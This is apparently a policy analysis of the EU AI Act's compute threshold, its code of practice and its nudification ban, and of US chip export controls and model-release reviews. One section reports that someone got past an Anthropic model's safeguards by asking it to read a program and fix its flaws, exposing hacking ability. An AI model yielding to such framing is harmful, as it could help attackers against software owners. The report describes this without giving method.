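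GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first known model above the line. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by the middle of 2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Steady growth from the 2025 count to that range would put the number at 50 to 80 in December 2026, but this estimate is rough because many developers keep their training figures secret.

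Part of the difficulty is that the Act combines a changing definition with a fixed compute threshold. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that "high-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that equaled GPT-4 would have met that definition in 2023 and would fall far short of it today, but the Act still presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

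The threshold also misses capable models that took less computation to train. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that better training methods will make any fixed threshold outdated. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a December 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations by using about 4 × 10^23 operations, or 4% of the threshold.

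*Beyond Training* (2026) adds that the threshold ignores computation at the time of use. Suppose a model with 50 billion parameters was trained on 20 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^24 operations. If it generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer instead of 1,000, it uses about a hundred times as much computation and can solve harder problems, but its training total stays below the threshold. The omission matters more than it did in 2023 because much of the progress since then has come from models that reason at length.

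Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, leaves a similar gap. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23 operations. Generating all of those tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model, at about two operations per parameter per token, would add 2 × 10^24. The total would be only about a quarter of the threshold, although the small model may have learned much of what the large one can do.

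The Commission can handle such cases individually by designating models below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 operations. But the Commission would first need to know which models deserved attention, and the threshold was meant to identify them.

### A power the Commission has not used

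The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, by adopting a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. The Omnibus, by comparison, took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, which is fast for an EU law.

The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026, according to *Beyond Training*, and there has been no sign of a change since. The Commission had planned to brief governments on an update a year earlier (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The review was one of the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis,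 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*), but in April the Commission had still not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Omnibus did not change the threshold either.

The Commission had some reason to hesitate to change the threshold. Fines became possible in August 2026, and a change shortly before then would have altered the duties of companies that had already prepared. It is also unclear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Raising it to 10^26, as some experts recommend, would remove many ordinary models from the list but would still leave out small, capable ones.

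The right threshold depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the worry is a specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, because a model with that ability is just as dangerous after better models appear. If the worry is that the newest models will behave in ways nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise with the frontier. The Act's definition follows the frontier, while many of the risks that developers test for are specific abilities, and changing the number would not resolve that conflict.

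### The code of practice

Although the chapter on general-purpose models was a late addition, its duties applied two years before the earliest high-risk duties now will. One reason is that the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice instead of waiting for formal standards. About a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups took part. Work began in September 2024, and the code was published on July 10, 2025, ten weeks late but before the duties started. The Commission's guidelines on which models the rules cover came out eight days later, two weeks before the duties applied, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

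Most of the leading US developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter asks developers to define risk levels in advance, decide which risks they would not accept, and describe how they will measure those risks.

The experts could finish quickly partly because the code has less legal force than a standard. A company that follows the code does not get the presumption of compliance that comes with a standard. The safety chapter also applies only to the few companies that train the largest models, while standards for high-risk AI have to work for thousands of companies, from banks to makers of medical devices.

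They also left much unsettled. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticizes the code for giving too little practical guidance on turning its requirements into working risk management. Fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still explaining how developers should decide which staff are responsible for which risks.

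Enforcement began in August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff that summer (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If OpenAI had released a leading model the day the duties began, nearly all of that model's customers would have switched to newer models by the time the Commission could issue fines a year later. The duties still have some effect, because a developer uses much the same safety procedures for its next model.

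In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluation of the most advanced models and for permission to coordinate with competitors on safety. Constantin (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of this had already been EU law since August 2025. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

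It is less certain whether the Act applies to models that developers use but have not released. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, thinks it may, while *Beyond Training* lists the exceptions for internal use among the Act's weaknesses.

### The ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude image. They first became popular in 2017, according to Euronews (2026), but the 2024 Act did not ban them. Its main requirement for deepfakes was a label, which does little to protect the person pictured.

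In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok new image-editing tools, and users of the social network X began using them to undress real people in pictures. Eunews reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images. Regulators opened investigations almost immediately under existing privacy and platform laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*.

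In mid-January, members of Parliament said they would seek a ban. They could add it to the Omnibus, which was already before them and had to pass by August, instead of waiting for a new proposal. The ban applied from December 2, 2026, less than eleven months after their announcement but nine years after the apps became popular.

It covers realistic intimate or sexual images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. Companies may not sell a system designed to make such material, or a general image generator that foreseeably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

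Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still available in Germany and Italy on the day the ban began. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The journalists tested ten sites with an AI-generated photo of a person who does not exist, and none refused because of the content. Many sites only ask users to tick a box confirming that they have consent.

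Three days is too short to judge a ban, but regulators were clearly not ready. Austria had still not named an authority to enforce it, according to the country's Green party, Grüne (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that the Commission had sent Apple, Google and Meta formal questions about how they keep such tools from spreading. The Commission was also taking comments on its draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

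Small sites outside the EU will be the hardest to reach. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that app stores, payment companies and web hosts share responsibility. Those companies are easier to find and have more to lose than the owner of an anonymous website.

### Naming a technology or naming a harm

The parts of the Act that became outdated fastest referred to a particular kind of technology. The 2021 draft defined AI with a list of programming techniques, which lawmakers replaced with a general definition before the Act passed. The draft also classified AI systems by purpose, which didn't work for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add a chapter on them. The Act's compute threshold reflects how companies trained their best models in 2023.

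The parts of the Act about specific harms and uses have lasted better. The ban on social scoring applies whatever software a government uses. The 2021 draft treated hiring software as high-risk, and the same entry covers a hiring tool that runs on a 2026 language model. The nudification ban should last too, because it covers the images whether they come from Grok or from a kind of model that doesn't exist yet.

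But a list of harms protects people only from the harms it includes. The Commission left nudification apps out of its draft even though they had existed for four years, so later technical progress cannot explain the omission.

Rules about harms also take longer to put into practice than a computation threshold, since a developer could compare its training computation with 10^25 on the first day. A maker of hiring software cannot tell whether its product is "appropriately" accurate until the standards bodies define the term, which they have not finished doing more than five years after the proposal. Regulators will face the same problem when they judge whether an image generator's safeguards are "adequate".

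The pacing problem therefore explains only part of the delay. For high-risk uses, more than half of the 79 months fall after the Act entered into force. Parliament and the Council showed in 2026 that they could change the Act in eight months, and a delegated act could change the threshold in less time. A faster legislature would not have written the standards, hired more staff to evaluate models or made the Commission choose a new threshold.

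## US rules on AI chips and model releases

The US government can restrict AI much faster than the EU can, but its restrictions are hard to plan around. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, released a rule setting new limits on overseas data centers that took effect three days later. The same rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip controls that BIS had issued 22 months earlier and had barely applied. In June 2026, the department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models within hours, then let them return 19 days later.

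The Bureau of Industry and Security can move this quickly because a 2018 law exempts export rules from the usual duties to publish a proposal, take comments and wait before enforcing the final rule, as its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has no such exemption for its power grid rules.

### Chips designed around the limits

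BIS first restricted sales of AI chips to China on October 7, 2022. A chip needed a license only if it had an arithmetic score of at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. The arithmetic score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and links that carried exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

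A month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic score as the A100 but slower links, at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia had more than a month to prepare, because the government had told it in late August, before the rule came out, that the A100 would need a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the rule the following October. It dropped the condition about links, so the A800 needed a license too, and it extended the rule to most chips that scored between 2,400 and 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. The H20's specifications were public within about a month of the revision, and Nvidia was selling the chip in volume by the spring of 2024.

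The H20's arithmetic score was only 15% of the H100's, but its memory was faster, at 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with 3,350. Memory speed matters because a chip has to read a model's weights from memory for each token it produces. For a model with 70 gigabytes of weights and a single user, the H20 could read all the weights 57 times a second, compared with 48 for the H100. This made the H20 good for running models, though it was poor for training them. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but Nvidia could still sell the H20 with that memory inside.

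Nvidia had slowed down its H20 chip to meet a US limit on exports to China, but in April 2025 the government told the company that the chip needed a license after all. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue, for chips and components it could no longer sell in China. Few other customers wanted the slower chip.

| Restriction | Chip that stayed below it | Time needed for the redesign | Time until the next change |
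|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A800 | 1 month after the rule | 12 months |
| October 2023 | H20 | About 6 months to sales in volume | 18 months |
| April 2025 | None of similar importance | No comparable redesign | 3 months, when the government relented |

Nvidia could respond quickly because it modified chips it already made instead of designing new ones, which takes two to three years. It turned off some of their circuits or links and, in the H20's case, added memory. BIS had to learn what each new chip could do, agree on a response with other agencies and write a rule that would not restrict too many other products. BIS took two to three times as long as Nvidia to respond in the H20's case, and far longer in the A800's.

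Any exact limit encourages this kind of redesign. If a chip that scores 4,800 needs a license and one that scores 4,799 doesn't, a manufacturer gives up almost nothing by choosing the lower score. It gives up even less if the limit leaves out something customers value, as the 2023 limit left out memory. The restrictions did less than a reader of the rules would have expected, though a Chinese developer still needed more than six H20s to match the arithmetic performance of one H100.

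### From the H20 to the H200

In July 2025 the US government reversed its position on the H20 and told Nvidia it would grant licenses. In August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue from the sales. Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the chip, however, and sales did not recover. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. Customers who have lost a supplier once have a reason to look for another, even after the government allows sales again.

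In January 2026 BIS went much further and agreed to consider applications to sell China the H200, instead of presuming that it would reject them. The H200 has nearly seven times the arithmetic score of the H20, which the government had blocked nine months earlier.

The January rule also sets numerical limits. A chip must score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, scores about 20,900. But BIS added two conditions that make redesigning a chip to fit these limits much less useful. The chip must already have been on sale in the US when the rule came out, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to US customers. A new chip made only for China would fail the first condition, and because it had no US shipments, its quota under the second would be zero.

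This design prevents evasion better than a performance limit alone, but meeting the conditions only gets an applicant a case-by-case review. In 2023 Nvidia could read the rule, build a chip that complied and sell it without asking for approval, whereas in 2026 it has to apply, certify that exports will not delay any US order, send samples to an American laboratory and wait for an answer. An exact limit helps companies plan but is also easy to evade, and BIS has reduced the evasion by making its own decisions harder to predict.

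### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last week of the Biden administration. It extended chip controls to the whole world and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes three categories of countries. The US and 18 allies and partners could buy chips with few restrictions. The 18 included Japan, Germany and Taiwan, according to the legal news site JD Supra. China, Russia and other embargoed countries could buy almost none. For everyone else, the rule would "cap the number of AI chips", according to Export Compliance Daily.

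Countries in the middle group, which included Poland, India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, each had a standard cap through 2027 of a total score of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. At 700 watts each, those chips would draw 35 megawatts, as much as one modest data center. Small orders did not count toward the cap, and operators that met strict security conditions could apply for much larger allowances.

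Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 for the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) was still filing formal comments in April. On May 13, two days before the main deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. That same week, the US and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The standard cap would have made a campus of that size impossible.

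The rule had an effect during the four months when countries expected it to apply. A developer choosing a site in early 2025 had to assume that the caps would be in force when its data center opened. It could move the project to an exempt country, pay to meet the security conditions, or wait. Waiting turned out best because BIS canceled the caps before anyone had to comply with them. Companies may therefore choose to wait the next time BIS announces a demanding rule with a distant deadline.

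The announcement also left part of the law unclear. BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule but had not repealed it, and the rule had moved to a different part of the regulations a 2023 requirement that covered sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. Exporters asked whether that requirement, one of the most important restrictions on sales to China, still applied. BIS did not confirm that it did until its guidance of May 31, 2026, a year after the announcement, according to Holland & Knight (2026). BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, 18 months after it had stopped enforcing it.

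The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed other rules even faster. In September 2025 it extended its controls to companies majority-owned by those already on its restricted lists. About six weeks later, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that change from November 10.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that was not allowed to buy a chip could still rent computing time on one from a data center in Malaysia or Singapore, because BIS did not consider providing computing power over a network to be an export. BIS gave that advice in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

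The November 2026 rule requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined computing-power score of 12 million across all linked sites. About 760 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s would reach it. Those B200s would draw only about a third of a megawatt, so almost any Chinese customer that trains large models will be over the limit.

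The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass them on (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It makes an exception for companies with US headquarters, so Microsoft can keep equipping a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian rival can.

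The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took 49 months to close the remote-access gap left by the first chip controls, then three days to put the new rule into effect. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the change to rapid advances in cloud computing, though companies were already renting chips remotely in 2022. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* links the timing to a scandal at Nvidia. Some of the $12 billion of chips in deals with Megaspeed may have gone to China, according to reports cited by Johnson. The scandal probably affected the rule's date more than its content, since Wiley calls the 132-page rule "long-awaited".

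Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or stop serving them, although their buildings have leases of 10 to 20 years. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of the delayed business may return once companies get licenses. SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, which suggests the government had good reason to tighten its controls.

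BIS also included statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, and Morrison Foerster considers those statements "contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice could have to defend a data center it thought was lawful when it was built.

### Two models withdrawn in an evening

The government began to intervene in model releases after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. On June 2, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order directing agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access for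 up to 30 days. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, LaCasse reported for the privacy association IAPP.

The 30 days run until the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, not until the public release. If those partners then test it for two weeks, the public waits about six weeks in all. The order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

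Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. On June 12, the US government sent it a letter barring all foreign nationals from using them, including those in the US and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check every user's nationality, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*.

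Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government how to get around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models could find the same minor flaws without any trick, and that no developer can yet prevent every such trick. It argued that developers would have to stop releasing new models if the government recalled models for this reason. Anthropic had an interest in restoring access to Fable, but outsiders could not weigh its argument against the government's evidence because the government did not publish any.

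Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and restored access on July 1.

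The letter's legal basis is unclear to outsiders. Wiley notes that BIS had long held that foreigners do not receive an export when they use software on a US server but cannot download it. Most Fable users were in that position. The Diffusion Rule had created a formal control on model weights, which might have told companies what to expect, but BIS was not enforcing the rule in June and repealed it in November.

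### Whether this is licensing

OpenAI was the next developer to release a major model. On June 26 it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm. The government cleared a general release on July 8.

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to a licensing system, because a request is hardly voluntary when the government has just taken a competitor's models off the market. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) notes that the public does not know which models the framework covers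 or who may see it. He worries that a president could use such a system to reward friends and punish critics. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the document (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

Conner's organization opposes much of what the administration does, but a think tank with different politics reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation generally favors lighter regulation, and its *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system an "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in June.

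The government says the system is voluntary, as it is under the terms of the order. A White House spokeswoman described it to *The New York Times* as a "common-sense approach" to working with industry. In the government's view, the June letter was an ordinary use of export controls against a specific security risk, and it lifted the controls once the risk had fallen. No law requires a developer to wait for approval, and Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that courts would quickly block a permit system without a basis in statute.

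That protection is weak against short-lived controls. A court can block a published permit requirement, but the controls on Fable ended in less than three weeks, before a lawsuit could have produced a final ruling. Conner's description fits developers' current situation better than the word "voluntary" does, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will probably wait for a signal from Washington before a major release, whatever the order says. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry would prefer a return to the previous administration's style of regulation, whose rules were written down.

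### What thirty days costs a developer

A leading model typically loses half its market share in about three months, so a 30-day review is long compared with its selling life. Under the decay formula from the OpenRouter sales data, a frontier version loses share at a rate of 2.78 a year as rivals improve. If a developer waits while its rivals do not, its share at launch is lower by a factor of

e^(−2.78 × 30/365) ≈ 0.80,

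or about 20%. The 90 days in the draft order would have cut it by half. This helps to explain why the length of the review mattered so much to developers.

Waiting hurts a leading US developer less if the others wait too, because they all keep roughly the same positions relative to each other. Developers outside the system would gain, mainly the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models. A 30-day delay would remove about a quarter of the best closed models' four-month lead. RANE raises this concern about the administration's policy.

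Some of the 30 days would overlap with testing that developers do anyway. Anthropic worked with the US government and others for weeks before releasing Fable, but that did not prevent the model's withdrawal. The present system's worst feature for developers may be that passing a review doesn't assure them that a model will still be available the next month. A business that builds a product on a model can plan for a known 30-day wait much more easily than for suddenly losing the model.

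### Fast rules and long-lived assets

The government has a good argument for acting quickly. A dangerous model can do harm within days, and a rule that takes five years to apply will take effect after several generations of models have been replaced. Quick action against a closed model is also fairly easy to undo. If the government was wrong about Fable, the direct loss was 19 days of sales and disruption for Fable's customers.

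An unexpected rule can hurt the owner of a data center building more than the owner of the chips inside it, because the building takes longer to pay back its investors. A $1 billion building that lasts 25 years has to bring in about $94 million a year to earn its investors 8% a year. If each year brings a 10% chance that a new rule will permanently end its business, the building has to bring in about $202 million a year to offer the same average return, an increase of 116%. For $1 billion of chips that last six years, the same risk raises the required annual income from $216 million to $301 million, an increase of 39%.

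A total loss is an extreme assumption, since the owner of a data center in Malaysia could look for customers from other countries. The owner could also move the chips out of Malaysia with a license, but not the building, its substation or the power plant that supplies it. Unpredictable rules therefore do the most damage to assets that cannot be moved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported in November that Singapore was reviewing the new controls. Investors there have seen three different US policies in 22 months.

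Even a law that passes slowly might not last. Congress ended tax credits for wind and solar power years early, and the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties six days before the first of them was due to apply. Investors most need to know how the government will treat commitments they have already made.

Conner proposes that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases if the law sets out the process. Under either proposal, the government could still act the same evening, but it would have to explain its decision soon afterward.

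One remedy for data centers is to apply new rules only to new projects. If BIS had exempted the data centers that already served Chinese companies, their investors would have kept the income they had planned on, but Chinese developers would also have kept using the chips that the controls were meant to deny them for as long as those chips lasted. A deadline of one or two years would be a compromise. It would cover much of a chip's most profitable period and give operators time to find other customers, while 90 days is barely enough to apply for a license.
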